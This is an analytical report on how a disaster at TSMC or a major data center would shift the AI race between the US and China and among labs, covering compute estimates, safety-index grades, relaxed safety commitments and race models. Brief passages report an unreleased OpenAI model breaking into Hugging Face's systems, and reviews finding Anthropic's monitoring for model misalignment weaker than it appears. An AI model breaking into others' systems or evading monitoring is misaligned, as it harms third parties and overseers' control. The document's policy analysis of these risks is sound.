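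### The case for a Chinese gain

*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is one of the few pieces to apply the catch-up argument to natural disasters as well as war. It warns that if China stops depending on Taiwanese manufacturing well before the United States does, a disruption in Taiwan would hurt American companies much more than Chinese ones. SMIC's fabs are on the mainland, so an earthquake at Tainan would leave them running.

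If TSMC stopped completely, China could briefly become the world's largest producer of new AI chips without making a single extra one.

China has also shown that it can build a large computer from its own parts. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with 40,960 Huawei-designed processors and Chinese HBM, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in 2026. Matsuoka considers it a few years behind American machines for AI work. It matters for its memory, because a country that makes its own HBM is less exposed to world shortages and prices.

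A disaster at TSMC might even ease Huawei's memory shortage. If TSMC's fabs stopped while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron kept working, HBM would pile up with no processors to pair it with. Export controls would still forbid selling it to Huawei, but smugglers would find much more of it for sale. This is an inference, and the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents if it received ten times as much smuggled HBM as China could supply that year. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible, but it assumes a normal market in which Nvidia wants all the memory it can get.

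### What Chinese developers would lose

Chinese developers also depend on TSMC. They own legally bought Nvidia chips, and the US and Chinese governments have now approved sales of the H200, which TSMC makes on a 4-nanometer process, according to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*. Smuggled Nvidia chips come from the same fabs. Some of Huawei's own supply also came from TSMC. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

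In a severe shortage, the United States would probably stop exporting H200s before it let American developers go without. Chinese customers who rent compute abroad could also lose access. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow such rentals, but after a disaster the owners could rent their chips to OpenAI or Anthropic for more money once existing contracts ended, and Washington could change the rules. Nobody knows how much compute this would affect, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount of US compute that China rents at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

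Even with enough Huawei chips, switching from Nvidia would take time. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software has presumably improved since, and a long shortage would give Chinese developers a strong reason to improve it further.

China's fabs also rely on foreign equipment. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) names lithography machines and memory as the hardest bottlenecks. An earthquake in Taiwan wouldn't cut off the machines and chemicals that China can still get from the Netherlands and Japan, but TSMC would urgently need many of the same supplies for repairs, so Chinese fabs might have to wait.

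A chip shock would hurt China's overall economy more than that of the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks, based on a model that traces chips through each country's industries. The estimate covers phones, cars and appliances as well as AI, so American AI developers could still lose more than Chinese ones.

### Years of output needed to match the American stock

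The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the total has grown 2.6-fold since then, it will be about 52 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That gives the United States roughly 37 million H100-equivalents and China roughly 5 million. If American deliveries stopped completely and China added only Huawei's 880,000 a year, then:

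years to match = (37 − 5) ÷ 0.88 ≈ 36

The 36-year figure only measures the size of the gap, since no chip will still be in use after that long. It would fall to 18 years if other Chinese designers together made as much compute as Huawei, and to a little over five years if Huawei's output doubled every year. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would let China catch up around 2031 or 2032. All of these estimates assume that the United States gets no new chips in the meantime, but it would get some even in the worst earthquake scenario.

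A six-month halt would only slightly reduce the ratio of US to Chinese compute, from 7.4 to about 6.8. Without the halt, the ratio would have grown to almost 11, again counting only Huawei's output as Chinese growth. So China would benefit mainly because the US lead had not widened.

The effect on models could be larger relative to the existing gap. If Chinese models are normally L months behind, and a disaster delays American developers by D months and Chinese developers by C months, then:

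remaining lag = L − D + C

Suppose L is six months and Chinese developers are delayed a quarter as long as American ones (both numbers are invented). By the earlier estimates, losing half of new supply for six months would delay American developers by 1.4 to 2.7 months, which would leave Chinese models four to five months behind. Losing all new supply for six months would leave them 1.5 to 3.7 months behind.

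The formula becomes less reliable as the lag approaches zero. A Chinese developer with nobody to follow would have to find the next improvements itself, which takes a lot of compute for experiments. A Chinese company could still release a model that is the world's best for a few weeks or months, but to stay ahead, it would have to make progress faster than rivals that have several times its compute.

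### An earthquake, a blockade and an invasion

Most writing about losing Taiwanese chips is about war, and its conclusions don't directly apply to an earthquake. The entries in this table are judgments about the most likely course of each event.

| | Earthquake at Tainan | Blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the fabs | Damaged, mostly repairable | Intact, but short of fuel and materials | Probably wrecked or unusable |
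| Length of the stoppage | Days to months; years in an extreme case | As long as the blockade, plus a restart | Years |
| Outside help | Engineers and spare parts arrive quickly | Little gets through | Almost none during the fighting |
| China's imports of chips and tools | Mostly continue | Sanctions likely | Largely cut off |
| Political response | Aid, and more money for fabs elsewhere | Negotiation, sanctions, perhaps naval escorts | Possible war between the United States and China |

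A blockade could cut off Taiwan's gas imports and so stop the fabs without damaging them. Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects that the economic disruption from a Taiwan conflict could begin without any fighting and would be hard to reverse. After an earthquake, almost everyone with influence over the fabs would want them running again, and many would help, as carmakers did at Naka in 2011.

A war over Taiwan would also cost the world economy far more than an earthquake. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026) gives a loss of 10.2% for an invasion and 5% for a blockade, and reports that China's economy would shrink by 8.9% to 16.7%. Even a very destructive earthquake at Tainan would leave ports, shipping and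 most trade with China working.

An earthquake would be better for Chinese developers than a war in one respect, because they could keep buying foreign tools and renting foreign compute while American developers waited for TSMC. In a war they would probably lose access to both, but a war could also stop TSMC for years. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that fighting would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry and disrupt mainland fabs less. It argues that China probably wouldn't gain much from capturing TSMC, because the company's advantage depends heavily on engineers who might refuse to cooperate.

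### Is Taiwan's chip industry a shield or a target?

The older view, called the "silicon shield" argument, is that chips protect Taiwan. On this view, China won't attack because a war would cut off chips its own industries need, and other countries have a strong reason to defend the island because they need the chips too.

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that export controls are weakening the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. China loses less from a halt in TSMC's production if it already can't buy TSMC's best chips, while the American lead in AI depends on those chips. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, they could see an attack as a way to both gain Taiwan and slow American AI.

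Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument also depends on timing. They think the US is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030, even though TSMC is building fabs and packaging plants in Arizona. An attack would do less damage to American AI once the US had that independence, so China would have a reason to act sooner.

They caution that Taiwan's status is above all a political question for the Communist Party, that China's economy is fragile, and that its armed forces have little combat experience. They add that Chinese leaders may also think Silicon Valley exaggerates how close it is to human-level AI. Kyle Chan supports this last point in written testimony to a US House committee, describing Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models, wide adoption and robotics than in a race to general AI. A government with those priorities would have less reason to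 start a war over AI chips. The H200 approvals also give China back a small stake in TSMC's survival.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI far more than Chinese AI, and could turn the West's chip advantage into a decisive Chinese lead. They write that many analysts see a double-digit percent chance of an invasion within ten years. They therefore want governments to subsidize domestic fabs.

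The 2026 figures support the direction of this claim much better than its size. An invasion would cut off the supply of new chips, but American companies would keep the tens of millions of H100-equivalents they already have. China would gain a decisive lead in compute only if the stoppage lasted many years while Chinese output grew very quickly, or if China also destroyed American data centers.

### Would an earthquake change those incentives?

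Neither work covers how an earthquake would change China's incentives, so what follows is inference. While the Tainan fabs were down, attacking Taiwan would do little extra harm to American AI, because the fabs would already have stopped supplying chips. That would weaken the motive that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe. But the shield would also be weaker, since China and everyone else would have less supply left to lose. These effects would partly cancel out, and both would fade as the fabs recovered.

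The American response might matter for longer. A serious earthquake would give Congress and chip buyers a vivid reason to pay for fabs outside Taiwan. If Chinese leaders believed they had a closing window, they could conclude it was closing faster. But the new fabs would still take years to build.

A stoppage of several months would also show Chinese leaders how well their economy copes without Taiwanese chips, which they can now only estimate. The shield might look stronger afterwards if Chinese factories had to close, or weaker if China managed well while American AI companies struggled.

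All of this probably matters much less than the political and military considerations. An earthquake could damage Taiwan's ports, roads and bases, which might tempt a Chinese government that already wanted to invade. But it would also bring foreign rescuers and sympathy. Disaster aid is a sensitive subject between the two governments, and Taiwan declined China's offer of help after the 2024 Hualien earthquake.

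### If the disaster struck China

A disaster in China would widen the American lead but hardly delay the frontier, because American developers don't use Chinese AI chips. The most damaging loss would probably be CXMT, whose main plants are in Hefei. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. If Huawei also gets 70% of CXMT's HBM, losing CXMT would remove seven-eighths of Huawei's Chinese HBM supply (0.7 out of 0.8). CXMT may also make the slower memory in Huawei's other chips, so a fire at its plants could affect around two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output.

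Huawei would have fewer ways to recover than Nvidia. Nvidia has three HBM suppliers, while export controls would prevent Huawei from openly buying replacement HBM. CXMT might also struggle to get new equipment for repairs.

Losing a data center would matter less. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute. But a regional power shortage could affect many sites at once. During the 2022 drought, Sichuan province, which gets most of its electricity from dams, ordered factories to close for days.

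### What open-weight models change

Chinese open-weight models make an American delay less harmful to ordinary users. Matsuoka reports that these models handle about 60% of the text that passes through neutral routers, services that send a user's request to any of many competing models. Routers serve only part of the market, and most ChatGPT and Gemini users never use one. But the figure suggests that many developers of AI products already find Chinese models good enough.

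These models would also be practical during a chip shortage. GLM-5.2 costs about one-sixth as much to use as the American models it competes with. In a standard compressed form it needs roughly 750 gigabytes of memory, so a company could run a copy on about ten H100s it already owned. An earthquake in Taiwan would not take away the model or the chips. Users who need the best model, for difficult research or long unsupervised tasks, would still have to wait.

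American developers would be worse off. They can charge high prices for a new model while no free model comes close to it. If their next model were three months late, open-weight models would have three more months to catch up with the current one. Some customers would switch, leaving the developers with less revenue to spend on chips.

If a Chinese developer did take the lead, American companies could still download its models, run them on their much larger stock of chips and study how they worked, as long as the developer kept publishing them. But the developer would then have a strong commercial reason to stop publishing its best models, and the Chinese government might want it to stop.

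## Would the advantage pass to less safety-focused developers?

The advantage could pass to less safety-focused developers, but in most cases the shift would be fairly small. Damage to Anthropic's main site would mainly help OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which outside experts grade a little lower on safety. Damage to data centers in Memphis would mainly hurt SpaceXAI, which the same experts grade much lower. A long chip shortage is more worrying, because it would favor developers that own their chips, and the two developers with the highest safety grades mostly rent theirs. Any developer that lost ground might also relax its safety standards to catch up.

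### Can anyone measure safety focus?

The broadest comparison of developers' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts in AI research and governance graded nine companies, using evidence up to June 3. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower policies and watermarks. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

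The table gives the overall result and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute grades SpaceXAI under its old name, xAI.

| Developer | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
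| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| SpaceXAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |

The gap between the top three and SpaceXAI looks reliable, since SpaceXAI has a lower grade than each of them in all six areas. The reviewers found no evidence that SpaceXAI has a meaningful safety team. The order within the top three is much less certain, because OpenAI leads in risk assessment and has the same grade as Anthropic for existential safety, the area most relevant to catastrophic risk.

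The index has several weaknesses. It relies mainly on public information, so a company that does careful work but publishes little can look careless. The institute cannot check most of what companies tell it. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own activities: whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. SpaceXAI did not answer the survey this time, which may explain a little of its fall from fourth place to seventh.

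These problems are worst for the Chinese developers. None of the three has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers were briefed on Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge the companies only by American habits, but they concluded that the grades largely reflect that regulation and are weak evidence of the companies' own initiative. Z.ai, the only one to answer the survey, reported a safety team of more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as users tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Alibaba Cloud earned some credit for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave.

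Reviewers with access to a company's internal documents can learn more, but they have covered fewer companies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developer's intentions was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's first place in an index built on public evidence may therefore make it look better than it is, though nobody has reviewed every rival in the same way.

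METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again judged the risk low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. In the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". So competition limits what outsiders can learn about safety, and a developer that had just lost part of its lead would have even more reason to keep such evidence secret.

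METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to an inside comparison of several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers did not, so outsiders know least about the developers with the lowest grades.

### A disaster at a data center

At the end of 2025, the two developers with the most concentrated compute were at opposite ends of the safety ranking of American developers. SpaceXAI had about 91% of its compute in Memphis, and Anthropic had about 39% at New Carlisle. A disaster at one of these sites could therefore have shifted the advantage toward either more or less safety-focused developers, depending on which site it hit.

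A rough way to compare the two cases is to average the five leading developers' index scores, giving each developer a weight equal to its compute:

average = (g₁ × c₁ + … + g₅ × c₅) ÷ (c₁ + … + c₅)

Here g is a developer's score and c is its compute in December 2025. Losing New Carlisle would have lowered the average from 1.96 to 1.91, and losing both Memphis sites would have raised it to 2.10. Both changes would have been less than half the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores.

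An average is a poor guide to who builds the most capable model, though. If Anthropic lost New Carlisle for months, the lead would most likely pass to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which both have slightly lower grades than Anthropic. SpaceXAI would have to overtake both of them to benefit much. A disaster at Memphis would have weakened SpaceXAI, the American developer with the lowest grade, but SpaceXAI was not in the lead, so the most capable models would still have come from the same companies.

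Anthropic now also uses both Colossus sites in Memphis, so an earthquake there would hit the American developers with the highest and lowest grades at once. SpaceXAI would still lose a far larger share of its compute, because Anthropic has large sites in other states. These include Lake Mariner in New York, which Anthropic shares with the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI expected that site to reach about 270,000 H100-equivalents by the end of October 2026. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind would gain on both Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

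### A disaster at a chip plant

After a long stoppage at TSMC, the advantage would go to whoever already had chips. Having chips has nothing to do with safety practice, but among the five leading American developers, those that own large numbers of them happen to have lower safety scores. Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent most of their compute according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), score 2.66 and 2.28. Google, Meta and SpaceX own large numbers of chips, and their AI divisions score 2.01, 1.32 and 0.65. With only five companies, this could easily be a coincidence, but a shortage would still favor the owners.

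Google DeepMind would probably gain most, since Google could give it chips from other parts of the business. It scores 0.27 points below OpenAI and 0.65 below Anthropic on the index, but many people would consider it about as careful as either, and the index is too imprecise to rule that out. A gain for Meta or SpaceXAI would more clearly favor a less safety-focused developer. SpaceX could also take back Colossus 1 when Anthropic's lease ends, or charge much more for it, which would shift compute from the highest-graded developer to the lowest-graded American one.

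Chinese developers would probably move closer to the frontier without taking a lasting lead. Their safety grades are low, so a smaller American lead would leave less careful developers with models nearly as capable as the best.

The last column of the table uses the index scores to compare the developers most likely to gain with those most likely to lose. All entries are for a loss lasting months.

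| Disaster | Who loses most | Likely gainers | Safety focus of those ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle destroyed | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Slightly lower |
| Memphis earthquake in December 2025 | SpaceXAI | The other four | Higher on average; same leaders |
| Memphis earthquake now | SpaceXAI, then Anthropic | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Unclear |
| Abilene destroyed | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | About the same |
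| Lasting damage across central Ohio | Google DeepMind, Meta | OpenAI, Anthropic | Slightly higher |
| Long stoppage at TSMC | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, then Meta; Chinese developers narrow the gap | Lower |

The TSMC row deserves the most weight, since it is the only one in which every American developer's plans change at once and the effect could last for years. But its outcome depends on how suppliers and cloud companies would divide the remaining chips. If cloud companies protected the developers they have invested in, the owners' advantage might largely disappear.

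### Lowering standards to recover

Safety could suffer even if the ranking of developers stayed the same. A company that lost a data center might keep its position by shortening its tests or releasing a model with weaker safeguards. Some companies' safety frameworks already allow them to respond to careless rivals.

The clearest clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards "more protective".

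A fire at Abilene would not meet that condition, because the clause depends on what a rival releases, not on OpenAI's own difficulties. A disaster could still trigger the clause indirectly if a shortage helped a developer with weak safeguards reach the frontier, and that developer then released a dangerous model. OpenAI could then lower its requirements too. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions, and its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The clause may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

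The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral promises "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe the new position as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what competitors do.

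The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own. The institute's summary quotes no clause from either company, but it reports one reviewer's view that under all the developers' frameworks "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". If that is right, a disaster that helped a careless developer gain ground could let several others apply their rules less strictly without breaking their commitments.

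Anthropic changed its policy without an earthquake or fire, so ordinary competition was enough to prompt the change. No frontier developer is known to have lowered its safety standards because it lost compute, but none has yet suffered a large, lasting loss.

Developers sometimes make sacrifices for safety under competitive pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin's criticisms included the company's dropped pause commitment, its deals for $500 billion of compute, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In reply, Amodei pointed to the delayed release of the Mythos model, strict filters against biological misuse, and the company's support for a California safety law when such support was politically risky. He conceded that the company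 could have handled the "second place" comment better.

Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively from the frontier. This is a reasonable argument for a careful company to compete, but it could become dangerous after a disaster. A developer that believes its leadership is good for safety could treat falling behind as a safety problem and accept more risk to regain its place.

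Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Benton, who was about to join METR, does not single out Anthropic, and he thinks it had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. If he is right, the differences between companies in the index matter less than the competitive pressure on all of them, and a disaster could do more harm by increasing that pressure than by changing which companies are ahead.

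Laws set a minimum that companies can't drop just because a rival is careless. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document meant to meet Californian and European requirements. But Calvin complained that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal deployment, which is when a company's own staff use a new model. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work on a recent model only after broad internal use had begun. A developer in a hurry could therefore take risks with a new model internally long before customers saw it.

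### What would safety work lose?

There is almost no public evidence on how much compute safety research receives. Epoch AI estimates each developer's total compute for research, training and inference, but gives no separate figure for safety. In its survey, the institute asked developers for the number of safety staff but not for chips, and only Z.ai gave a staff number. None of the five leading American developers appears to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety.

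OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that it had sometimes struggled for compute, and Fortune reported that it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI's compute was growing quickly at the time, so a safety team would presumably find it even harder to get chips if a disaster had made them scarcer for everyone.

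Some safety work needs a lot of compute. OpenAI told the institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with one of its most capable kinds of model, which runs at maximum reasoning effort and reads each agent's full conversation and reasoning. In a shortage, OpenAI could save chips by using a smaller model or checking fewer conversations, but it would miss more misbehavior. If it also ran fewer agents, there would be less to monitor, so monitoring might not suffer in proportion to the shortage.

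Outside testers could lose access too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both gave them higher limits than ordinary customers get, but said the number of queries could depend on technical feasibility. A tester who gets half as many queries is less likely to find a rare but dangerous behavior. Research on how models work internally would be even easier to postpone, because neither customers nor regulators are waiting for it.

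But a developer wouldn't recover much by taking all the compute used for safety research. Suppose research gets half of the developer's compute and safety gets 5% of that half (an invented share), which is 2.5% of the total. Cancelling all safety research would then make up for less than a fifth of OpenAI's 14% loss at Abilene in December 2025, and only about 6% of Anthropic's 39% loss at New Carlisle. If the developer instead let safety teams keep their chips, a shortage could even help them by giving them more time to study existing models before more capable ones arrived.

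Cutting testing time would probably be more tempting. Two developers told the institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before release was more than two weeks. If moving a training run after a disaster delayed a model by 74 days, as in the earlier example, skipping a two-week test would recover about 19% of the delay.

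## Would a disaster make developers race harder?

A disaster would probably make developers race harder if it brought a clear leader's closest rival close enough to catch up, but it would change little if it delayed everyone equally. These answers come from simple mathematical models, because no frontier developer has yet suffered a large, lasting loss of compute. The models differ on whether a developer that falls behind would give up or take bigger risks. A long chip shortage could also give developers time for safety work and a chance to agree on a slower pace, but without an agreement, the pressure to race would return when chip supply recovered.

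### A race in which safety costs time

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

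Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the second team gets s × (1 − e). To win instead, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. It gains by doing so if:

s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or more simply, s > Δ/e

The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e, where its rival no longer gains by undercutting it. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can win with complete safety.

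In this model, one unit of capability helps a developer as much as dropping all precautions, so a lead can be expressed in months. Suppose dropping all precautions would save five months and enmity is 0.8 (both numbers are invented). A leader that is three months ahead has a lead of Δ = 3/5 = 0.6. It chooses a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the chance of a catastrophe is 25%. If a fire delays the leader by two months, Δ falls to 1/5 = 0.2, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of a catastrophe rises to 75%.

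| Shock | Lead afterwards | Winner's safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 0.75 | 25% |
| Leader delayed by 2 months | 1 month | 0.25 | 75% |
| Leader delayed by 3 months | None | 0 | 100% |
| Leader delayed by 7 months | Rival ahead by 4 months | 1 | 0% |
| Rival delayed by 1 month | 4 months | 1 | 0% |
| Both delayed by 6 months | 3 months | 0.75 | 25% |

In this model, a disaster that hits the leader is most dangerous if it leaves the leader and its rival tied. A larger disaster that gives the rival a clear lead makes the race safe again, because the new leader is as willing to be careful as the old one. These percentages are not forecasts.

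When the teams' capabilities are known, only the gap between the top two matters in the model. An earthquake at Memphis that crippled SpaceXAI would not change the model's result, since SpaceXAI was not one of the leaders. If three developers were about level, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may be now, losing one would leave the other two just as close. So in the model, the danger of a disaster narrowing the gap arises mainly when one developer is clearly ahead.

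Enmity matters as much as the gap. If enmity were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the leader could be completely safe before the fire, and the chance of a catastrophe afterwards would be 50% instead of 75%.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, where a large µ means that ability matters much more than risk-taking. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, their formulas give a 25% chance of catastrophe if neither team knows either capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and 52% if both know both.

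However, openness can be safer than secrecy. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. The chance is lowest, at 50%, if no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own.

Rivals would learn of a fire at a large data center within hours, and they could estimate from satellite images and permits how much compute had been there. They would know less about what research the developer had lost or how soon it could rent replacement compute. If an earthquake in Taiwan stopped production at TSMC, everyone would know, but few would know how many spare chips each rival had. The model can't predict whether this mix of public and private information would raise or lower the risk.

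### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. The laggard has a real chance of winning, unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader always cuts its safety far enough to stay ahead. In each period of the newer model, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. If a state waits long enough to reach the highest level of knowledge, it can deploy the technology safely and be sure that it works.

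A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why it might not wait. Suppose it is certain to lose if it does. Losing costs e, a catastrophe costs 1 and winning costs nothing. If an immediate attempt has a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a catastrophe, the laggard prefers to gamble when:

e × (w + d) > d

A laggard is most dangerous when it badly wants to avoid losing and still has a fair chance of winning. With enmity e = 0.8, w = 20% and d = 10%, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.10, so the laggard gambles. If it is so far behind that w is only 2%, the left side falls to 0.096 and it gives up. If w is still 20% but e is only 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and it also holds back.

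If such a laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but is more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak. The leader may also deploy sooner than it would like, to end the race before a desperate laggard causes a disaster.

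The two models' answers for each kind of shock are:

| Shock | *Racing to the Precipice* | *Safety Not Guaranteed* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader loses ground but stays ahead | Risk rises | Risk falls if a capable laggard was already desperate, and otherwise tends to rise |
| Second-placed developer loses ground | Risk falls | Risk rises if it becomes desperate but is still capable, and falls if it becomes too weak to try |
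| Both lose the same amount of time | No change | No change if the gap in knowledge stays the same |

A leading developer that had just lost its main data center might fit the description of a capable laggard well. It would still have its staff, its models and most of its methods, and it would probably believe it could recover. It is harder to judge whether it would want to win badly enough to gamble. American AI companies rent compute to one another and hire one another's staff, which suggests that they are less hostile to one another than enemy states are.

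Enmity between the United States and China is presumably higher. A long stoppage at TSMC would probably narrow the gap between them for a while. In the model, a laggard that was too weak to compete becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up.

### Which assumptions carry the result?

Most of the pressure in both models comes from the assumption that one winner takes a very large prize. So far, no AI release has ended the race. Several companies sell competing AI systems, and one that falls behind can return to the front with its next release. In such a market, a few months' delay hurts a developer but doesn't put it out of the race, so it has less reason to abandon precautions. The assumption would become more realistic if the first developer to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead.

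The models also treat safety purely as a disadvantage to the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that careful practices attract staff and customers, which pushes rivals to copy them. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies usually become more interested in those practices. Amodei has an obvious stake in this view, and he concedes that competition also pushes companies the other way. Still, if he is even partly right, a developer that cut its precautions after a disaster would gain time but lose some staff and customers.

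In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can improve its score only by taking fewer precautions. A real developer could also rent chips, raise money, cut free services or borrow ideas from published research. The more of these options it has, the less it needs to save time on testing. It would have fewer options in a worldwide chip shortage.

Both models also assume that the players understand the risk and would be harmed by a catastrophe themselves. A developer that underestimated the danger would cut more corners than either model predicts. Stafford and colleagues' results are also optimistic because, when their model has several stable outcomes, they report the one with the lowest risk.

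The models are most useful for showing that a disaster wouldn't necessarily make developers race harder or ease off. They can't give the probability of either outcome, because nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies or how much time a company saves by skipping safety work.

### What players did in simulation games

The closest thing to an experiment is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams represent the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years, and in it every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator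 determines the results, partly by rolling dice.

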